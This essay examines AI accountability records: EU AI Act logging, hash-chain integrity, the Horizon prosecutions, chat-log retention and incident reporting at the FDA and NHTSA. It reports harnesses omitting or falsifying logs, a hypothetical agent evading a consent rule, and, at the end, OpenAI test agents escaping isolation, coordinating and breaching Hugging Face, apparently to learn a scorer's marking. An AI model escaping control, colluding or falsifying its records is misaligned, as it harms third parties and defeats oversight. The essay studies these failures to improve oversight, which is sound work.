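| Could a person have intervened? | The system acted | Who had the authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| Did a barrier between two departments hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file |
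| Was delegated authority valid? | The agent used a permission | Whether anyone had limited or revoked it |

A company could therefore comply with the logging duty in Article 12 even if its log contains no evidence that the oversight required by Article 14 was possible. Janssen doesn't claim that Article 12 requires anything more.

The argument holds for a single decision, but it follows almost automatically from defining a basic log as one that lacks the necessary information. Janssen concedes that the argument would be trivial if companies' logs already contained that information. He has designed an experiment to find out how much the difference matters. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions, one using basic logs, one using logs that also trace where information came from, and one using full records. The argument would fail if the panel with basic logs did as well as the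 panel with full records. Janssen had not run the experiment when he published the design in July 2026.

An investigator can also use evidence beyond a single log entry. The bank's permission settings, staff manual and employees could all show whether employee 117 was able to overrule a recommendation, and so could one logged case in which the employee did so. Many entries together can help show whether the oversight was effective. Suppose the employee reviewed 5,000 recommended refusals and overruled one. A second team rereads a random sample of 200 and finds that 12 were wrong, or 6%, which suggests about 300 wrong refusals in all. An overseer who corrects one error in 300 isn't providing effective oversight, even if they have the authority to overrule. But that finding depends on the second team's judgement, which the log did not contain.

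An organisation should decide which questions its log must answer before designing it. If the bank wants to show that its employees had control, it should record when they opened the file, what the screen displayed and which options they had. These records still wouldn't show what the employees understood.

### When an agent works across several companies

Now suppose the bank replaces its scoring system with an AI agent. The agent reads the application, requests a report from a credit bureau, asks a payroll company's agent to confirm the applicant's job, and emails the decision. The warehouse worker was born on 3 April, which she writes as 03/04. The bank's agent reads this as 4 March. The payroll company's agent finds no employee with that birth date, and the bank's agent refuses the loan.

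The bank's log reads "employment not confirmed". The payroll company's log holds thousands of requests from that day, including one with the wrong birth date. To find the error, the investigator has to match the bank's entry to that request, which requires an identifier that both companies recorded.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample log entry for one agent delegating a task to another. The entry contains a shared identifier for the whole job, a reference to the task that led to this one, the identities of both agents, the permissions used and the outcome. An investigator could use it to match the bank's entry with the payroll company's, but still wouldn't find the mistake, because the sample has no field for the content of the request. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found a similar gap in a draft internet standard for agents' identities and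 permissions. The draft's minimum log fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email.

A log of successful actions can also hide how the agent got them to succeed. If the credit bureau rejected a request because the applicant had not consented, and the agent then obtained the report by stating a different purpose, the final request would look proper on its own. *Auditable Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how many phases of a job the record covers, as well as how many actions. Otherwise an auditor can't tell a normal action from a retry that got around a rule.

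Someone also has to keep the records consistent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this job to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents, which here is the bank. The bank would probably need a contract requiring the payroll company to log the shared identifier and hand over its entries after a complaint.

### Complete, unaltered and true

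People often call a log reliable without specifying which of three properties they mean. A log is complete if it contains every event it is supposed to cover. It has integrity if nobody has altered it since the system wrote it. It is true if its entries match what happened. A log can have one of these properties without the others.

Zhao illustrates the difference with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy is that a person must approve every external email with an attachment beforehand. The agent keeps its own log, a separate server records approvals, and the firm's mail gateway records deliveries. An auditor examines four emails from March:

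- For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the server holds an earlier approval. The email met the policy.
- For another, the agent logged that a user clicked "confirm" in its chat window, but the approval server has no approval. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy.
- For a third, the agent's log lacks the identifier that would link it to an approval, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Someone may or may not have approved the email, so the auditor can't decide.
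- The fourth appears only in the gateway's record. The agent's log passes every test for tampering but omits this email. The agent may have sent it outside its usual route, or a person may have used the same account.

One email that clearly lacked approval would disprove the claim that a person approved every such email in March. To support the claim, the auditor would need to know that the records cover every email and that a person approved each one. The auditor can't tell from the agent's own log whether it is complete, because an omitted email leaves no trace in it.

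### How a hash chain works, and what it protects

Companies often protect a log's integrity with a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code. With a good one, changing a single character produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly construct another text with the same code.

When the system writes its first entry, it calculates a code from that entry. For the next entry, it calculates a code from the new text together with the previous code, and it repeats this for every later entry:

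code of this entry = hash(this entry, code of previous entry)

In a toy version, the code starts at zero, and each new code is the remainder when (3 × the previous code + the applicant's score) is divided by 97. Suppose the bank refused an applicant who scored 603, well above the limit of 560, and somebody later changes the score to 503 to justify the refusal.

| Entry | Score | Original code | Code recalculated after the change |
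| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 541 | 56 | 56 |
| 2 | 603, changed to 503 | 92 | 89 |
| 3 | 588 | 88 | 79 |

An auditor who recalculates the codes gets 89 for the altered entry, but the log contains 92, so the change is obvious. Deleting or reordering entries would usually cause a mismatch too. (Real hash functions produce codes so long that accidental matches are practically impossible.)

However, anyone who controls the whole log can replace 92 and 88 with 89 and 79, and the chain will verify again. One defence is to include a secret key in the calculation. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested this against five kinds of tampering, 100 times each, and detected all 500 attempts. But the attacker in those tests did not have the key, and a bank that keeps the key can still rewrite its own log.

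A stronger defence is to give the latest code regularly to someone outside the company. If a regulator received the code 88 on 14 January, the bank could no longer present a chain that ended in 79. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) does this by periodically publishing codes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that if a company operates its own tamper-evident log, others still have to trust the company. Even if it sends codes out regularly, the bank could rewrite anything it had logged since the last one. The AI Act does not require any of these methods.

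None of this protects against an entry that was false or missing when the system wrote the log. The software that runs a coding agent, known as a harness, usually also writes the agent's log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to one harness, then made the harness omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

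Ordinary software can leave unintended gaps in logs. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, as released. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, its logs lacked actions that the model had requested. The harness had rejected replies that contained several requests or invalid ones, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Deliberate falsification also happens outside experiments. Kainan and Hershman report that reviewers found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they examined after an OpenAI security incident in July 2026.

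Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs and asked readers to spot the changes. One AI model identified 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another identified 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Panels of three people identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

Comparing the log with a separate record worked far better. The researchers recorded, outside the harness, what passed between it and the model. On logs from a model not used to develop the method, this comparison revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Two AI models read the source code for that survey and agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks.

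The separate record has to be independent of anyone who might want to falsify the log. Zhao treats a mail gateway run by another team in the same firm as independent. That seems reasonable for catching a faulty agent, but managers who wanted to hide something could still change both records. Two records can also agree and both be wrong. If the warehouse worker's employer had given the payroll company the wrong birth date, every log would be complete, unaltered and consistent, and the bank would still have wrongly refused her.

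### The Horizon prosecutions

British courts convicted hundreds of people on the basis of false computer records. The records came from Horizon, accounting software without AI that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. The technology company Fujitsu ran it. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who manage most branches, entered each transaction, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster of theft or false accounting, and it could prosecute the case itself. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette.

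One of Horizon's faults came to light at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland in 2015. A subpostmaster recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. When the screen did not clear, they pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the accounts showed £24,000 that did not exist. A hash chain over those entries would have passed verification, since nobody had altered them.

The law made such records hard to challenge, because courts in England and Wales have presumed since 2000 that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Before then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that section 69 "serves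 no useful purpose" (quoted in the Law Gazette) and recommended its repeal. The Post Office had written to the Commission in support of the change during its review in 1995, Computer Weekly reports.

The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption. If the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it worked. In practice, the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults that a subpostmaster needed. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly sought information about Horizon's faults before her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

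In December 2019 the High Court ruled in a civil case brought by 555 claimants, mostly subpostmasters. Mr Justice Fraser studied Fujitsu's internal fault records, including a "known error log" that the Post Office had resisted disclosing. He found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its errors had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. Horizon's accounts were therefore inaccurate, and there was no assurance that they hadn't been altered. The court learned this mainly from records kept separately from the accounts.

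The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. Parliament overturned hundreds more with a special law in 2024.

The presumption still applies despite the scandal. In January 2025 the government asked for views on it and proposed that any reform should cover evidence "generated by software", including AI, but not material that a device merely captures, such as text messages. An AI log would be hard to classify because it contains both the system's inputs and its outputs.

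In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to restore section 69, arguing that a lone defendant could not take on a large company or look inside its software (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She withdrew it and in March proposed a more flexible version, under which courts could admit unchallenged computer evidence but would have to be satisfied that it was reliable if someone reasonably challenged it. In the March debate, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He noted that criminal justice still functioned in both countries. But he understood that the minister preferred to change court rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too.

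The main argument against a general duty of proof is the workload, since computer records appear in huge numbers of routine cases, including driving offences. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to establish in every case that a computer worked. The committee instead approved draft rules to promote compliance with existing law on hearsay and computer output, and ministers were to consult the peers who had spoken in the debates. The committee signed new procedure rules in June, but its *12 June 2026 minutes* do not mention computer evidence. Court rules can encourage earlier challenges and fuller disclosure, but they probably can't abolish a common-law presumption.

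### Keeping logs without keeping everything

Fujitsu's error log could help the subpostmasters only because it still existed. Investigators have good reason to want companies to keep records for years, well beyond the AI Act's six-month minimum, but those records can expose people's private lives.

A US court faced this conflict in 2025, in a copyright case brought against OpenAI by the New York Times and other publishers. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and feared that users were deleting the evidence. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. On 13 May Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered consumer accounts and many business customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose contracts ruled out any storage. OpenAI objected that it would have to break its privacy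 promises to people uninvolved in the case, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

The duty to keep new deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge affirmed the order in January 2026. Such a sample is a sensible compromise for estimating how often ChatGPT copies articles, but it would be of little use for establishing what ChatGPT had told a particular person.

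*Raine v. OpenAI* depends on the record of one person's conversations with ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found the conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that nobody intervened even though OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that the complaint quotes the chats selectively. It says the full record shows that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

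The two sides are arguing partly about completeness, so a court needs whole conversations. The chats show what ChatGPT wrote, but only OpenAI's internal records, including the alleged flags, can establish what its systems detected and what staff knew. If Adam had deleted his chats, his parents would probably have found nothing on his phone, and OpenAI would have deleted its copies within about a month under its usual policy.

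In January 2026, the European Commission ordered the social media company X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok, its built-in chatbot, until the end of the year. Grok had been producing sexualised images of real people, including children, at users' request. The Commission used its powers under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and opened a formal investigation later that month. An order like this can preserve engineers' messages and test results that automatic logs don't contain. It can't recover anything the company has already deleted, so its value depends on how quickly the authority acts.

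Companies can reduce the conflict by storing less. Zhao recommends that a second record keep only the fields needed to check a particular claim. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests removing sensitive fields from the logged inputs, encrypting selected fields, and limiting who may read them and for what purpose. Each choice has a drawback. If the bank had removed birth dates from its agent's log, nobody could have seen that the agent misread the warehouse worker's. Encrypting the dates would be better because an investigator with permission could still read them.

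Hash chains create another difficulty because deleting one customer's entry breaks the chain. The bank can avoid this by chaining only the codes and storing the text separately. After it deletes the text, the chain can still be verified, but nobody can read the decision. The remaining code may reveal personal data if the original had few possible values. There are only about 36,500 birth dates in a century, so a computer could hash them all in less than a second and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each date before hashing it prevents this, as long as the bank deletes the number along with the text.

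## Do incident-reporting duties bring failures to regulators' notice?

Even a complete and accurate log stays on a company's servers until a regulator has a reason to ask for it, which an incident report should provide. The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems is untested because it does not apply before December 2027. But US regulators have collected reports on medical devices for decades and on automated vehicles since 2021. Their experience suggests that reporting works best for events anyone can recognise, such as a crash, and worst for errors visible only across many cases.

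### Medical devices

US law requires a medical device's manufacturer to tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The manufacturer usually has 30 days, or five if the public needs urgent protection. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

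Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to the database and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 594 (63%) concerned two products, a bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes in patients' samples (319) and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor (275). The study's text gives a figure of over 98% for fewer than five devices, which is hard to reconcile with its own table, where the four most-reported product types account for 82%. On either figure, most of the 823 devices had few reports or none.

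The reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 includes the location of the event. About 32% omit the date, compared with 21.9% of reports on medical devices in general, and 30% omit the reporter's occupation, compared with 12.7%. These gaps are a particular problem for AI, whose accuracy can change with the setting and the user. Manufacturers can't always fill them. In one report, DarioHealth wrote that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

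The recorded type of event can also mislead. Only two reports describe a death, and in both the caller either told DarioHealth that the device was not to blame or did not suggest that it was. In a case recorded as an injury, an analysis by the company HeartFlow missed a patient's heart disease, but the company traced the mistake to a human analyst. The WAVE Clinical Platform, a remote monitoring product, has two reports, both recorded as malfunctions, and in each the system had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. An official who ranked products by number of reports or recorded deaths would probably have overlooked it.

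### Why the form suits a cracked implant better than a wrong prediction

The reporting system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. When an implant cracks, one patient's case establishes the failure. But if software estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and she turns out to be healthy, her case alone doesn't show that the software failed, because one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy.

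Babic and colleagues extend the example to 100 patients. The software gives each of them an 80% chance of having the disease, but only 30 have it. Reviewing ten patients together might be enough to expose the error, because if the 80% figure were right, the chance of finding three or fewer cases among them would be below one in a thousand. But each report concerns one event, and no single event here looks like a malfunction.

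The same difficulty applies to drift and to software that makes more errors for one group than another. It would also have applied to Epic's sepsis model, since each patient it missed could look like a difficult diagnosis. And if doctors find a tool useless, they may ignore it, and then nobody has a reason to file a report.

Even when someone reports an AI error, others may struggle to find the report. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports with an international coding scheme that has 27 top-level categories of device problem, one of which covers all software, including AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes a search across several countries' databases in which researchers had to screen reports by hand because the automated text analysis they tried was not accurate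 enough.

### The US crash-reporting order

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or "Level 2" driver assistance. Automated driving systems do all the driving, as in a robotaxi, while Level 2 systems steer and control speed but require a person to stay attentive. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

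Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has "notice" of a crash once it hears an allegation from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. The company does not have to decide who or what was at fault. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the reporting deadline depends partly on whether the provider thinks its system caused the harm.

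The 2025 amendment, in force since 16 June of that year, gave companies more time to report serious crashes. They used to report within one day and update the report on the tenth day. They now have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also covers crashes after which a vehicle needs towing. Companies report lesser crashes of these systems monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000 or the automated vehicle hit something.

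NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to file a monthly report when they had no crashes. This saves paperwork, but a company can now conceal a crash by staying silent, whereas before it had to file a false statement. New York's hiring law has the same weakness.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA says that Level 2 crash reports have informed "numerous" investigations, and that it looks for missing reports by checking police records, news stories and consumer complaints. It expects about 110 companies to make 9,574 filings a year, including 3,704 first reports of Level 2 crashes and 5,425 first reports of crashes with automated driving systems. At two hours per report, the companies would spend about 19,200 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the earlier rules.

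Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, objected that the amendment did little about under-reporting. The risk is probably greatest for Level 2 systems in private cars, because a carmaker may not hear of a crash unless the car transmits data or the owner complains. A robotaxi operator, by contrast, owns its vehicles and can check their camera footage. The data also contain classification errors. According to NHTSA, some companies had labelled driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse.

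### Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. Some of them briefed officials that day. The company planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Staff never mentioned the dragging aloud in their briefings to NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video fully and clearly in three of the day's meetings.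 The law firm also found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision.

That afternoon Cruise filed its one-day report with NHTSA. The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's description left out everything the car did after its first stop, as did its ten-day report. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash. But NHTSA had held a copy of the full video since 3 October.

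The California DMV took longer to learn of the dragging. In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the department wrote that the video it saw on 3 October ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency, which a spokesperson identified to CalMatters (2023) as NHTSA. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video at the 3 October meeting, but the California Highway Patrol, which also attended, supported the DMV's account. Quinn Emanuel's forensic review could not establish which version had played.

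| Authority | Finding or allegation | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California DMV | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information | Driverless permits suspended, October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Information withheld for 15 days | $112,500, June 2024 |
| NHTSA | Two incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million, September 2024 |
| US Department of Justice | A false record intended to influence an investigation | $500,000, November 2024 |

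The commission's penalty was the legal maximum of $7,500 a day. Cruise had first offered $75,000, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024). In the criminal case, Cruise admitted the offence under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The fines totalled about $2.1 million. The suspensions, which grounded about 150 robotaxis in San Francisco, surely hurt Cruise more. Cruise also recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reports.

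The reporting duty partly worked, because NHTSA knew of the crash within a day. The car's cameras had recorded everything, and people left information out only when they summarised the footage. An agency that expects thousands of reports a year has to rely on such summaries to decide which videos to study. The wording of the form also mattered. If the form had required only "a summary of the incident", Cruise could have argued that its account was adequate.

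After the scandal, Cruise reviewed its older reports and amended four more to add necessary details about its system's role. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Without the scandal, NHTSA might never have learned that these reports were incomplete.

### Waymo and the school buses

Cruise had to report its case but left out the worst part. The order did not require Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to report that its cars were passing stopped school buses, because the cars had not hit anything.

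US drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, since children may be crossing. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October in response to "a media report" (Michigan Public, 2025).

The news from Atlanta prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. The buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm. The district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year and wrote to Waymo and the authorities. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of these violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software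 updates were in place.

Waymo updated the software again on 17 November. It told Axios that it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025), and it refused the district's request to suspend service at school times. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The violations continued, and by late January the district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026).

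One of these happened on 12 January 2026. The empty car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo's records presumably contained the question and the answer, but somebody had to compare the answer with the scene to recognise that it was wrong.

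In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after the 17 November 2025 update. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

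Neither fact shows whether the update helped. The period after it was much longer than the period before. If, for example, there had been 24 violations in the three school months before the update and 36 in the nine school months since, most would have happened after it, even though the monthly rate had halved from eight to four. The number of Waymo cars on the road and the number of districts checking their footage may also have changed. The lack of citations that Waymo pointed to is weaker evidence than a lack of violations, because a car is cited only if a camera or a police officer catches it. Still, the Austin footage showed that the update had not eliminated the fault, which no one could have learned from Waymo's assurances.

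### The study of 480 public incidents

For AI in general, most of the evidence comes from public databases that volunteers and researchers compile from news stories and similar sources. Mumtaz and colleagues started with the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance. That left the 480 incidents mentioned earlier. Internal monitoring had detected 24 of them, and outsiders had detected the other 456.

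The team then used automated keyword searches and each incident's recorded details to judge whether the company had met various duties. In 77.1% of incidents, it found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires. Among incidents serious enough for the Act's reporting rule, 82.9% had no evidence of a report.

These percentages are weak evidence of how many companies broke the law. A journalist writing about a faulty system has little reason to mention the company's monitoring plan, and a confidential report to a regulator would not appear in the press. The researchers still counted missing evidence of monitoring as non-compliance. They were more careful with EU data-protection law, classing 92.2% of the relevant incidents as having insufficient evidence. The AI Act's duties were also not in force for these systems at the time, and many of the incidents happened outside the EU.

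The study's most striking comparison also reflects how compliance was measured. Companies complied at least partly with the monitoring duty in 87.5% of incidents detected by internal monitoring and in 5.3% of the others. The researchers counted how an incident came to light as part of the evidence for compliance, so the first group scored well almost by definition. They warn that this group is small and that its companies may be better run in other ways.

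The split between 24 and 456 is more informative, but it covers only failures that became public. If the companies had also found and quietly fixed another 976 failures, internal monitoring would have detected 1,000 of 1,456, or 69%, and the database would be the same. The study does establish that outsiders usually have to expose a failure before the public hears of it.

Mandatory reports may not improve the public record much. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that reports under the AI Act go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them.

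### Why a count of reports is hard to read

Reporting a failure brings a company immediate costs in staff time and perhaps an investigation, a recall or a lawsuit, whereas concealing it costs nothing unless someone finds out. If a company expects a report to cost $1 million and thinks a concealed failure has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, it has a financial reason to report only if being caught would cost more than $10 million. Cruise's fines alone would not have reached that amount, though the loss of its permits might have.

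When the cause of a failure is unclear, companies can have an honest reason not to report it, but they can also use the doubt as an excuse. On 12 January the Waymo car behaved correctly until a person gave it a wrong answer. An analyst made the HeartFlow error, but the company reported it anyway. If a rule covers only harm that the AI caused, companies can decide every doubtful case in their own favour. NHTSA avoids this by asking only whether the system was on and whether there was a crash. A hiring tool has no equivalent of a crash, since a rejection made while the tool is on may be correct.

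A count also means little without a denominator, the number of times people used the system. With it, the number of reports breaks down as:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

Take three invented makers of software that reads medical scans.

| Maker | Scans | Harmful errors | Share reported | Reports | Reports per million scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 million | 200 | 60% | 120 | 120 |
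| B | 1 million | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 40 |
| C | 4 million | 800 | 15% | 120 | 30 |

Maker B's software is five times as likely as A's or C's to make a harmful error, but B files the fewest reports. Even after dividing by the number of scans, A appears four times as bad as C, although their error rates are identical, because A is more candid or better at noticing its errors. If A had reported only 30% of its errors the year before, its reports would have doubled with no change in the software. Babic and colleagues say that the two companies that dominate the FDA's data may likewise be more diligent about reporting.

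Reported incident rates are more trustworthy for events that are hard to hide. Police and reporters notice most fatal crashes, so the share reported should be close to 100% for every company. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Raaj and McGregor, 2026) uses self-driving cars as its main test case because incident rates per distance travelled are available for them. For most other AI, it proposes that expert panels judge which of six phases a type of incident has reached, much as health officials track a disease from incomplete data. Knowing the phase may help an authority set priorities, but it doesn't show which of two products is safer.

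### Proposals for better reporting

Several of the proposed reforms would have companies report more than harm that has already happened. Sidhu and colleagues describe a debate over whether the law should also require reports of minor incidents and near misses, in which a failure happened to hurt nobody. Supporters argue that harms too small to matter individually can add up to severe harm. Such a rule could cover failures like the school-bus violations, which a regulator would presumably want to know about before a car hits a child.

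Commenters asked NHTSA to add near misses to its order, but it declined in May 2026 because of the burden. The concern is reasonable, since 100,000 near-miss reports at two hours each would take 200,000 hours a year, about ten times the whole current programme. A lighter version could require companies to count near misses automatically and file full reports for a random sample. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise already imposed something similar on one company, requiring regular reports of known traffic violations (whether or not the police had issued a citation), software updates and the miles driven in each postcode. If the same terms had applied to every robotaxi company, Waymo would have had to report the school-bus violations it knew about.

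NHTSA also declined to add a mileage requirement to its order, describing the reports as an early warning and not a means of comparing companies. However, the agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and Mondaq reports that the proposal may require companies to disclose their fleet sizes and mileage.

For medical AI, Babic and colleagues suggest quarterly updates alongside reports of single events. Manufacturers would tell the FDA when the training data had changed substantially or the conditions of use had changed. They would also check whether similar patients get similar results. Such an update could expose the miscalibrated software in the earlier example, provided the manufacturer had to compare the software's predictions with actual diagnoses.

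Other proposals would make it safer for people to report failures. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system that lets US pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report hazards and mistakes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though not for an accident or a crime. A similar scheme for AI could encourage an engineer to report a near miss, but it should not protect a company that files a misleading account of an injury. The EU's whistleblower rules protect employees who report breaches of the AI Act, and California's SB 53 protects certain staff at frontier developers who disclose catastrophic risks. Such protection matters in a case like Cruise's, where more than 100 people knew what the report left out.

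NHTSA has rejected another suggestion, that every report be independently verified, partly because this would delay the first warning. Checking a sample afterwards would avoid the delay and could also show how much a company leaves out. Suppose auditors examine some of maker B's scans and find 50 harmful errors, only two of which B had reported. That suggests B reports about 4% of its errors, so its 40 reports imply a total of roughly 1,000 errors. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two matches. It will also be lower than the true total if the auditors and the company tend to notice the same conspicuous errors, so the auditors need evidence that does not depend on the company, as the Austin school district had from its bus cameras.

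## What did the 2026 incidents at AI laboratories show about alerts and reports?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. OpenAI had alarms, security staff on call and detailed records of what the models did, and its staff had noticed a problem more than six weeks earlier. The incident is therefore a useful case for studying how people decide what to do after they see a warning.

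The models were taking a test of how well they could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the test would measure the models' full abilities. An outside review by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation were in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the intrusion. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has released. The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how an automated scorer would mark their test.

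### Three warnings before the breach

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security alarm went off, and responders traced the activity to agents taking the test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
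| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Nothing, because it did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
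| 19 July | An alarm flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated, stopped the test, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July |

OpenAI's failure to act on warning signs probably did more damage than its failure to notice them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that the company "missed and failed to act on", but people or alarms picked up something wrong three times before the breach. Record-keeping was not the main difficulty either, since OpenAI's records were good enough for investigators to trace the agents' first known unexpected action back to 20 April.

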